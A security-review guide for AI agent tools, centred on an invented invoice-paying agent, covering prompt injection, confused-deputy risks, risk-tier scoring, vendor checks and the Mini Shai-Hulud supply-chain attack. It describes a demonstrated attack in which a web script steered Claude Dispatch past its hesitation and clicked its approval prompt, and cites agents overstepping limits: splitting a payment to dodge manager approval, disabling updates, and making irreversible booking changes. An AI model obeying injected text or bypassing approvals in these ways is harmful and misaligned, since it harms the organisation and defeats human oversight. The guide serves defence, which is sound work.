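# Security review of browser plugins, code-execution sandboxes and RPA tools used by AI agents

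## What the three kinds of tool let an agent do

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools, with little or no human action between steps. The model by itself only produces output such as text, so it needs other software to open a web page, run a program or enter a payment. Three common kinds of tool are browser extensions, code-execution sandboxes and the robots used in robotic process automation (RPA). A security reviewer works out what such a tool could do to the organisation's data, money and systems, and decides whether the safeguards around it are good enough to let it run.

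In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". This discretion makes the review unusual because an agent picks its actions as it runs, from whatever its tools allow, whereas an ordinary program takes the actions its programmers wrote into it.

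### How a tool call works

A tool call is a model's request to use a tool. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the model never runs anything on its own. The developer gives it a list of tools and the required format of each tool's inputs. The model then writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another call or finishes.

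Ordinary code stands between the request and the action, so it can refuse a request no matter how the model arrived at it. This helps customers only when they control that code. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually sees the call after it has finished.

Tool results need as much attention as the requests. They enter the same conversation as the user's instructions, so any text an outsider wrote in a result also reaches the model.

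In this made-up example, a company's finance agent handles 400 invoices a month from 60 suppliers. The agent reads supplier portals and a webmail inbox through an extension in a browser where a clerk has already signed in. It parses the invoice files in a sandbox, then starts an unattended RPA robot that enters the payments in the accounting system. The set-up is plausible, since UiPath, a vendor of RPA software, uses a tool that checks invoice numbers as an example in its documentation for agents.

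### What each tool can read, change and send

A browser extension is an add-on program inside a browser that can read or change pages. Anthropic's extension for Chrome, for example, needs permission to read page text, click, type, take screenshots, switch between tabs, download files and connect to other Anthropic programs on the same computer, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) explains that an agent works from screenshots or a structured list of the page's elements, and acts through separate calls such as click, type, scroll and navigate.

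Most of the extension's access comes from the logins already in the browser. It can read what the signed-in clerk can read and change what the clerk can change by clicking. It can also send messages without any special permission, by typing into a compose window and clicking the send button. Some information leaves the browser without the agent sending a message. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that whatever is visible in a tab where the agent is working is captured in screenshots, which become part of the conversation with the model. If a payroll message is open beside the invoice, the model gets both.

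A sandbox is an environment that runs code while limiting what the code can reach on the host (the computer and operating system underneath) and on the network. Agents write and run code because a short program does arithmetic more reliably than a language model. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a sandbox in which the agent can run system commands and create, edit and parse files. The code has no internet access and can reach only its own workspace, though finished files can be exported. Some other sandboxes have network access or share folders with the host.

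Even a tightly closed sandbox protects only the host and the network. Park concluded in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* that isolation alone does not make code safe, partly because hostile code can tamper with the user's documents inside the sandbox. In the invoice case, code in the sandbox can copy a wrong account number from a PDF into the spreadsheet it produces.

An RPA robot is software that carries out a recorded or programmed procedure in business applications, usually under its own account. UiPath distinguishes attended robots, which work alongside a person under that person's account, from unattended robots, which start on a trigger and need no human supervision. Unattended robots suit privileged operations. In UiPath's example, a robot logs in, checks each submitted expense report against a fixed rule, such as a maximum amount, and approves those that pass.

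An agent can start such a robot as one of its tools. UiPath's *Automations* explains that in UiPath's product someone must explicitly add each procedure to the agent, which then supplies the inputs, such as a text and a number. The robot's steps stay the same, but a model may now decide whether a payment goes through, which a fixed rule used to decide, as well as the payee and the amount. If an organisation approved the robot years ago, that approval did not cover a model making these decisions.

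For the invented company, the access looks like this:

| Tool | Can read | Can change | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Supplier portals, the inbox, anything else visible in its tabs | Portal records, messages in the inbox | Emails, web forms and uploads in the clerk's name |
| Sandbox, network closed | Invoice files that the agent puts in | Those files, and the figures taken from them | Results and finished files, back to the agent |
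| Unattended RPA robot | Accounting records that its procedure opens | Payment entries | Payment orders, under the robot's account |

The rows affect one another because the agent carries material from one tool to the next. Data can still leak from a sandbox without a network connection if the agent can paste the sandbox's output into an email.

### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

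Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Suppose an invoice contains a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to a new account. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the invoice and may act on it.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so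 far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Training and filters can make an attack less likely to work, but David C expects that they may never rule it out. Anthropic screens both the content its extension reads and the actions the extension takes, and still tells users that the risk "is not zero". A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

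A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, the RPA robot can enter payments in the company's accounting system, which suppliers cannot do themselves. If a supplier's email leads the agent to start the robot, the robot uses its privileges on the supplier's behalf.

The idea is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own permission, and no way to keep the two apart.

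David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises assuming, as the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. This assumption is pessimistic, since most attempts will fail, but it is the right one for estimating the possible loss because it doesn't depend on guessing how often attacks succeed.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The invoice robot has to pay into bank accounts already on file, but it never has to add or change one. If the robot's login doesn't let it add or change bank accounts, the hidden line about a new bank can mislead the agent without causing the robot to send money to a stranger.

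In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that if a privilege is misused, investigators have fewer programs to check because fewer hold it. But least privilege would not stop a robot from paying an inflated invoice from a supplier whose account is already on file, since the robot would need no extra right to pay it.

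David C relays a stricter version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Applied literally, this forbids the invoice agent as designed. A supplier may submit an invoice and perhaps ask about its status, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email could do only those things and could not start a payment. A company that still wants the agent has to put a check between the email and the robot, such as review by a person or a fixed comparison with the purchase order.

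### Why approving the software is not enough

Ordinary software approval is mostly about code. A reviewer checks who published the program, looks for known vulnerabilities, considers the permissions and approves a particular version, which the organisation then trusts. This fits how desktop computers work. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI company Perplexity observes that Windows, macOS and Linux all treat application code as trusted.

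Hardy's compiler is an example of the gap. By Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output file was originally correct and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Nobody could have found the fault by reading that code alone.

An agent adds a further difficulty because the tool's behaviour then also depends on text encountered at run time. The same version of the extension may enter only genuine invoice data on Monday, then forward a confidential message on Tuesday because of an email that arrived overnight. A code scan would find no fault, because on both days the extension clicks where the model directs it, as its developers intended. The reviewer also can't read the text in advance. At 400 invoices a month, the invented company receives 4,800 documents a year written by outsiders. The portals restrict who can write there, but anyone who learns the webmail address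 can send the agent text.

The agent also acts with someone else's access. When the robot enters a payment, the accounting system receives a valid request from an authorized account, and the log records a normal transaction. The customer remains responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic tells users of its extension that they are responsible for the messages it sends, the purchases it makes and the data it changes.

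Vardanyan, who built and ran a commercial browser agent, considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable when an agent has a user's full privileges across banking, email and company systems. *Building Browser Agents* recommends specialised agents with limits that program code enforces and the model cannot override. Vardanyan has such a product to promote, so the case against general-purpose agents deserves some caution. But David C, who has no such product, also prioritises fixed safeguards outside the model over attempts to keep hostile text away from it.

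Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among those who responded to NIST that established security practice still applies to agents but needs adapting. For example, an extension from an unknown publisher is a bad idea whether or not an agent is using it.

### Four sources of harm

NIST's request separates ordinary software vulnerabilities from risks that come with the model: hostile data, planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. Organising these risks around the tools gives four sources of harm that a review has to cover.

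- A malicious or compromised tool. Somebody built the tool to do harm, or took over an honest one, perhaps through an update. The invoice extension might copy the whole inbox to a stranger's server. A model with a planted backdoor belongs here too.
- A flaw in an honest tool. The vendor meant well and made a mistake, such as a bug that lets code in the sandbox reach the host.
- An honest tool steered by hostile text. Every component works as built, and the hidden line in the invoice still leads the agent to request a payment to the wrong account.
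- An agent that oversteps by itself. There is no attacker. Told to clear all invoices by Friday, the agent splits a large one into two payments so that each falls below the amount that needs a manager's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates to keep a system running without interruption.

One incident can involve several of these problems, as when hostile text leads an agent to run code that exploits a bug in the sandbox. They are worth separating because the evidence for each is different. The publisher's identity and its control over updates help a reviewer judge whether a tool is malicious, but are of very little use in judging whether a stranger's email can steer it. Patching a flaw quickly does not prevent that steering either. Filters for hostile text cannot stop an agent that oversteps when no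 such text is present.

However, a steered agent and an overstepping one can send the RPA robot the same well-formed request, with a payee and an amount. Fixed limits on whom the robot can pay and how much therefore work against both, and the reviewer doesn't have to know which kind of agent sent the request.

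## Setting the scope and depth of the review

Before checking individual tools, a reviewer sets the scope and depth of the review in five steps. The reviewer lists every tool in use, names an owner for each, records the account it acts under, maps the data entering and leaving it and any irreversible actions it can take, and assigns it a risk tier. The tier determines how much work the rest of the review involves.

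### Tools, owners and accounts

The list has to include tools that staff installed themselves, because a request for approval usually names only the products somebody wants to use. In the invoice case, those are the extension, the sandbox and the RPA robot. The clerk's browser might also have a grammar checker and a personal AI assistant, both of which can read the pages where the agent works. Reviewers can find such tools by checking the extension lists of managed browsers, software inventories and sign-in records, and by asking the clerk.

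Any such list soon goes out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies on 1 May 2026, recommends that organisations keep a trusted register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent not on it.

Each tool then needs a named person who is accountable for it. The US General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) divides this job between a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor is responsible for compliance and oversees who has access to the software. The custodian runs it from day to day, changes its passwords and monitors its inputs and outputs. The custodian should have about the same access as the software, because someone who can't open the accounting system can't check what the software entered there. In the invented company,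 the head of finance could be the sponsor and an automation engineer the custodian.

The account a tool uses determines what the tool can reach and whose name appears in the logs. The extension uses the clerk's account, so the webmail log shows the clerk's name even when the agent sent the message. The General Services Administration warns against running automated workers on shared service or group accounts, where they are harder to tell apart.

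An account name alone gives the reviewer little information about what the agent is supposed to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorized to take. The reviewer should therefore write the permitted actions beside each account. For the robot's account, the entry might read "enter payments to suppliers already on file, for invoices that match a purchase order".

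### Mapping the data and the actions nobody can undo

The map shows each connection between the tools and the outside world. For every connection, the reviewer notes what passes along it, who could have written that material, and whether the company could undo the result. For the invoice agent, the map might look like this:

| Connection | What passes | Who could have shaped it | Can the company undo the result? |
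|---|---|---|---|
| Portals and inbox to agent | Invoices, emails, page text | Suppliers, or anyone with the webmail address | Yes, if the agent has not yet acted on it |
| Agent to sandbox and back | Invoice files, then figures | Suppliers and the agent | Yes, by parsing the files again |
| Agent to inbox and portals | Emails, forms, uploads | The agent, after reading suppliers' text | Not once a message has gone out |
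| Agent to robot to accounting system | Payee and amount | The agent, after reading suppliers' text | Only until the bank sends the money |
| Other extensions to the agent's own website | Possibly commands | Whoever controls the extension | Depends on what the agent can reach |

A company can make an action reversible by delaying it. In the payment row, for example, if the accounting system holds payment orders until a daily run at four o'clock, a clerk can still cancel a wrong one at three.

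Reviewers should judge reversibility action by action, because a task that seems harmless can include a step that nobody can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted time frame. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

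### Why connections need review too

The last row of the map covers the other extensions, which are not part of the invoice agent. A flaw in Claude Dispatch shows why they belong on the map. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Dispatch lets a user message Claude from a phone and have it work on their desktop computer, using the files and apps there.

In *ThisBash Escape* (4 November 2026), Weizman reported that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on Claude's website. A browser extension able to control that website could therefore instruct the desktop program as if it were the user, and run commands on the computer without exceeding its browser permissions.

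In the test, a script on the web page sent Claude an instruction to install a software package, which opened the Calculator app as a harmless stand-in for hostile code. Claude hesitated at first because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after another message written as if by the user. It also asked for permission, but the request appeared on the page the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow".

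According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch denies requests left unanswered for ten minutes. This safeguard helps a user who is away from the screen, but not when hostile software answers for them.

Weizman ran the test on one computer. Dispatch connects devices, so the same method should also reach another computer signed in to the same Claude account, although Weizman did not demonstrate this. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers reported no real attacks, but they had seen personal Claude accounts with the cross-device feature enabled on their customers' work computers. A malicious extension on an employee's home computer might therefore reach a work laptop, and a review limited to company purchases would miss that link.

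The researchers told Anthropic about the flaw on 14 May. By their account, Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On 13 October, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. When The Hacker News covered the flaw on 6 November, Dispatch no longer took new users but still worked for existing ones on some plans. Its help page did not mention retirement, and the researchers said that week that attackers could still exploit the flaw. A company should assume the flaw is still there until it has confirmed that Dispatch is off on its own machines.

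Weizman blames the design, because a signed-in web session does not prove that the user authorised a command on their computer. The demonstration is good evidence about Dispatch, but Weizman published no test to support the claim that two related features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack. Weizman's employer, Forever Security, sells endpoint security and so benefits from concern about extensions.

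One reviewer could have approved the extension and another the desktop program without either making an obvious mistake, because the problem was the connection between them, which neither product's list of permissions would reveal. For each connection on the map, a reviewer should find out what the less privileged side can make the more privileged side do, and how the receiving side checks who sent the request. Where approval requests appear also matters. The invoice company should show its payment approvals in the accounting system or on a separate device, because anything that controls the clerk's browser could also click an approval button in the browser.

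### The joint guidance of May 2026

The six agencies behind the May guidance come from the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence-sharing partnership. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

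- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals or fakes its identity.
- Design and configuration risks include unvetted components and permissions that a system checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that reach a goal in an unintended way, mislead people or follow an attacker's text.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside data, which let one fault spread.
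- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace an action to its cause, for example because the logs are incomplete.

The Dispatch flaw is mainly a structural risk, as is part of a scenario in the guidance that closely resembles the invoice agent. In that scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate, as they do when the invoice robot makes a payment. A minor tool should therefore get the same risk tier as the most powerful system it can influence.

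The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend confirming that each third-party component comes from a trusted source and is up to date. Agents should use only tools and versions on an approved list (an allowlist), with all others refused, and the organisation should regularly verify that the listed versions are secure. The list should specify versions because an update can change what a tool does. The agencies also warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones, and that some tools load new packages while running. Carefully checking names against the allowlist catches the imitations, but the list doesn't cover new packages unless the organisation also controls what a listed tool may load.

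The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent, which reads a business inbox and makes payments. The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

OpenAI's guide, by contrast, describes agents taking on complex roles across business systems. It recommends that security teams verify on whose behalf an agent acts and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. OpenAI sells agents, so its optimism is unsurprising. But the joint guidance also gives some support to wider use. It recommends human approval before high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would have little purpose if every agent did only low-risk work. Firm limits, such as those on whom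 the robot can pay and how much, also make a task less risky.

However, limits sometimes fail, as the approval step in Dispatch did. Concern about the powers of agents is also growing. Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, had moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third in its 2026 list for language models. The term means giving a model more power to act than it should have.

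The agencies' advice is the better default, partly because they base their caution on the current immaturity of security practices and standards. A company that departs from it should be able to name the limit that contains each high-impact action and show that the limit works. It can also start with less access and expand it in stages, as the agencies recommend. Deciding what counts as low risk is the hard part, and a reviewer needs a method for it.

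### Scoring the invoice agent

The General Services Administration offers the most direct method in its playbook, whose latest version, 1.2, dates from December 2022. The playbook supplements US federal policy but is not policy itself. It applies to the invoice agent because it covers "digital workers", software that does a business task much as a person would and makes some decisions by itself.

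The reviewer scores six factors and adds up the points. A total of 0 to 35 means Low potential harm, 36 to 55 Moderate, 56 to 90 High, and 91 or more Critical. A few answers also set a minimum tier regardless of the total. For example, access to personal information puts a digital worker in at least the High tier.

The first column of the table below scores the RPA robot as it was before the agent was added, when it followed a fixed rule. The second scores the whole invoice agent. The third scores the agent again, assuming that it has access only to a separate mailbox for invoices and that a person approves each payment. All three columns treat suppliers' contact details as ordinary business data, which a stricter reviewer might dispute.

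| Factor | Robot alone | Whole agent | Agent after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works unattended | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Most sensitive data | 5 (accounting records) | 55 (personal data in the inbox) | 5 (invoices only) |
| Network access | 5 (internal) | 10 (internal and internet) | 10 |
| Effect of the output | 25 (outside organisations) | 25 | 25 |
| Type of account | 10 (standard) | 10 | 10 |
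| Acts on its own conclusions | 0 (fixed rule) | 10 (no human review) | 5 (after human review) |
| Total | 55 | 120 | 65 |
| Tier | Moderate | Critical | High |

Connecting the robot to the agent adds 65 points to the robot's score and moves it up two tiers, even though its procedure is unchanged. The inbox accounts for 50 of those points. The separate mailbox would therefore take little effort for its effect, since it alone would bring the whole agent down to 70 points and the High tier.

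Human approval alone lowers the agent's score by only 5 points, to 115, which is still in the Critical tier. Such a small deduction is defensible at this stage because nobody has tested whether the approver would notice a changed account number, although it seems too little for the one step that could stop a wrong payment.

The result also depends heavily on judgement. If the company regards paying suppliers as critical to its operations, the effect of the output scores 90 instead of 25 and the total rises to 185. The reviewer should record the reason for each answer so that others can challenge it.

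A more serious gap in the playbook is that no factor covers who wrote the agent's input. An agent that reads only the company's own records could score the same as one that reads email from strangers, even though prompt injection is a much greater danger for the second. The matrix also omits reversibility, so the reviewer has to take that from the map.

### Two other methods

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) fills the gap about input. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check.

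The invoice agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, can access the inbox and accounting system, and sends messages and payments. Under the rule, it therefore needs the approval step that barely changed the playbook's score.

The company could instead try to split the work between two sessions, one that reads invoices and another that starts payments. But if the first session passes free text to the second, that text can include a hostile instruction. The first session would have to pass only a few fixed fields, such as invoice number and amount, which ordinary code then compares with the purchase order.

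The rule is quick to apply but does not determine how deep a review should go. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against other problems, such as an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves requests without reading them.

OWASP's scoring system for agents, called AIVSS, rates individual flaws. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version, 0.8, to 19 March 2026. The calculation starts from a flaw's score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10. It then adds an uplift for the agent's powers:

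Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten agent factors include the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, its memory and its links to other agents. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

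In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant through conversation. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the agent factors add up to 6.5. The resulting uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, for a final score of 7.1 (High). Most of that score comes from the agent's powers, so OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. Strong safeguards would multiply the score by 0.67, lowering it to 4.7 (Medium). That multiplier is provisional because OWASP chose it by consensus and has not yet calibrated it against real deployments.

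AIVSS is a poor way to set the first tier because it scores flaws, and a reviewer who has just finished the map has none to score. It is more useful after testing, for deciding which flaws to fix first. Even then it may not separate them much, because all ten of OWASP's worked examples, which assume no effective safeguards, are rated High or Critical.

A reviewer can set the initial tier by applying Meta's Rule of Two and then the playbook's matrix. An agent with all three of the rule's properties should get at least the High tier, whatever its matrix score, because the matrix doesn't account for hostile input.

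### What each tier requires

The General Services Administration's playbook sets duties for each tier. A Low worker only has to be rescored whenever its code changes. From Moderate upwards, the organisation documents the business need, appoints a sponsor and custodian, and checks for least privilege. It reviews the code after major changes at Moderate and after every change at High. At Critical, the sponsor and custodian reconfirm their responsibility every six months instead of every year, and the playbook suggests a sponsor as senior as the chief information security officer.

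These duties mostly concern identity and oversight, so a company reviewing agent tools has to add its own technical checks. One reasonable scale looks like this:

- Low: confirm the publisher, version and permissions, then add the tool to the allowlist.
- Moderate: also examine the vendor's evidence and the tool's settings.
- High: also test each tool with hostile input, and confirm that its limits hold.
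- Critical: also test the tools together, using people who did not build the system, and require a senior manager's decision.

OWASP proposes a similar arrangement, in which a committee from several departments assigns a High, Moderate or Low classification. The classification determines how much testing a system needs before release, whether testers should stage attacks on it, and whether the decision goes to a more senior board. A company also needs enough skilled people to carry out the checks it has chosen. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) describes a separate OWASP framework for comparing an organisation's governance of agents with how far it has adopted them. If governance is behind adoption, the company should reduce the agent's access until the agent falls into a tier the company can review properly.

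The invoice agent, as first designed, gets the Critical level of review. The sandbox gets the same level, even though it has no network connection and would score low by itself, because the robot's payments use the amounts it calculates.

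## Reviewing the vendor: questions, evidence and contract terms

A company can test much of a tool's behaviour itself, but only the vendor knows how long it keeps customers' data, which subcontractors receive the data and who can release a new version. The invoice company has at least three vendors to ask, one each for the extension, the sandbox and the RPA robot, and a fourth if another company supplies the model.

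### Questions and the answers that should stop approval

The reviewer should settle the third column of this table before sending the questions, because a bad answer starts to look negotiable once colleagues have spent months on the purchase. The column is meant for High- and Critical-tier tools. For a Low-tier tool, some of these answers might only justify giving it less access.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Answer that should stop approval |
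|---|---|---|
| How long do you keep our prompts, files and screenshots, and does anyone train models on them? | The data terms for the exact plan on offer, and the retention settings in the company's own account | Retention has no end date, or the company cannot refuse training |
| Which subcontractors receive our data? | A dated list of what each one receives, and the notice period for additions | The vendor will not name them |
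| Who can change the model, the tool or its permissions, and with what notice? | A release history, version numbers for model and tool, and the names of the roles that approve a release | The vendor can change any of them without telling customers |
| Which logs can we obtain? | An export from one complete task, with each tool call, its inputs, the account and any approval | Nobody records tool calls, or only the vendor can read the record |
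| How do you receive and fix reports of flaws? | A public reporting address, and past advisories with dates and fixed versions | A confirmed flaw affects a feature the company needs, and the vendor offers neither a fix date nor a workaround |
| How soon will you tell us about an incident? | A contract term with a time limit, and a notice from a past incident | The vendor accepts no duty to tell customers |
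| How have you tested for prompt injection and sandbox escape? | Reports that give the version, the number of attempts and the results | The vendor has run no tests, or promises that no attack can succeed |

Vendors commonly offer different data terms to consumers and businesses, so a clerk who signs in to the extension with a personal account may put the company's invoices under consumer terms. A vendor that promises not to train on data may still keep conversations to investigate abuse.

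A vendor's subcontractor can lose a customer's data even if the customer has never heard of that subcontractor. UiPath's *Trust Center*, a web page for customers' security teams, reports an October 2026 incident at Fireworks AI, one of its subcontractors. UiPath found no sign that the incident affected customer data and replaced all its Fireworks AI keys. A customer with an up-to-date list of UiPath's subcontractors could have asked about the incident on the day it became public.

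The invoice company should ask each vendor to export its logs for one test invoice. Together the exports should show which email the agent read, what code it ran, which payee and amount it gave the robot, and who approved the payment. If the three records share no task number or reliable timestamps, an investigator may be unable to match them.

### What the certificates examine

Vendors often answer a questionnaire by sending certificates. These save work on routine matters such as staff access and backups, if the reviewer knows what each one covers.

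- SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the vendor's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months.
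- ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the vendor identifies its risks, chooses controls and keeps reviewing them.
- ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It covers matters such as responsibility for AI systems, assessment of their effects on people, and the management of data and suppliers.
- AI-CAIQ is the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire about AI controls. Vendors fill it in themselves, so it makes them easier to compare, but nobody else has necessarily checked the answers.
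- AIUC-1 is a standard written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines an audit of the vendor's controls with technical tests, including hostile inputs.

The reviewer should first check the scope of each document. An ISO certificate may cover only one product or office, and a SOC 2 report may leave out the subcontractor that runs the model. SOC 2 reports also list exceptions the auditor found and controls the customer must operate, and both lists are more informative than the auditor's overall opinion. The reviewer should also check how old each document is. In November 2026, UiPath's Trust Center offered a penetration test report from 2024, although the company had since released 2026 versions of its products, so the reviewer should ask for a newer report.

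None of the five shows that a hidden line in a supplier's invoice cannot steer this agent, or that code in this sandbox cannot reach its host. SOC 2 and the two ISO standards mainly examine how a vendor runs its organisation, and a well-run vendor can still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in white text on a white background. AIUC-1 comes closest because it includes attacks, but its tests apply to the configuration the testers used, and the invoice agent has its own combination of inbox, sandbox and robot. The test report behind the certificate is more useful, especially the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal.

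### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

NIST has been developing control overlays for AI systems, known as COSAiS, that would adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. Two of the five planned overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

Neither of NIST's overlays for agents has reached a draft, so no vendor can meet them yet. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 and offers only an annotated outline from January, for predictive AI. The same update renamed the project COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Reviewers may therefore see either the old or the new name.

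The overlays will be optional for most companies once they are published, since NIST invites organisations to use whichever suggestions apply to them. In the meantime, NIST (2026) has published a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. A customer and a vendor can use it to agree on what they mean by a particular attack, but it does not set a standard for products to meet.

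### The Mini Shai-Hulud attack

Good paperwork is also weak evidence about the code a vendor takes from others. Vendors build their products largely from packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish. The main public registries for packages are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud, a program that spreads by itself, began moving through npm. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the worm stole a developer's credential for publishing packages, added itself to every package the credential gave access to, and republished them.

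A criminal group known as TeamPCP released a variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, in spring 2026. It first hit packages related to the software company SAP in April. The largest wave began on 11 May with TanStack, an open-source project whose React Router package has about 12 million downloads a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

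The earlier waves began with a stolen credential, but this one began with a proposed change to TanStack, an open-source project. Anyone can propose such a change, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges. The attackers' code altered a cache of files that one build saves for later ones. According to Akamai, a maintainer accepted a legitimate change about eight hours later, and the normal release process loaded the altered files. The attackers' code then took a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

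Each infected package searched the computers that installed it for passwords, cloud credentials and publishing rights, then used those rights to infect more packages. SecurityWeek's *TanStack, Mistral AI, UiPath Hit in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* reports over 170 affected packages, with at least 401 malicious versions and files published within five hours. The victims included Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, whose package is meant to make language models safer.

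UiPath accounted for 65 of the packages. Wiz's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) lists packages for working with robots, building agents and using Orchestrator. Orchestrator is UiPath's RPA control server, the central service that stores procedures and credentials and starts the robots. If the invoice company's automation engineer had installed a working copy, the worm could have taken any control-server password saved on the engineer's computer.

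Two days after the attack, Wiz reported that a bug made by the attackers stopped the malware from working in the UiPath and Mistral AI packages on npm. UiPath's customers were lucky, because no certificate or questionnaire had protected them.

OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware reached two employees' devices and took some credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

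Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the software company replaced its exposed credentials but missed one. An attacker used that credential to copy all the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. The copied material included business contacts' names and email addresses. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with code delivered to users.

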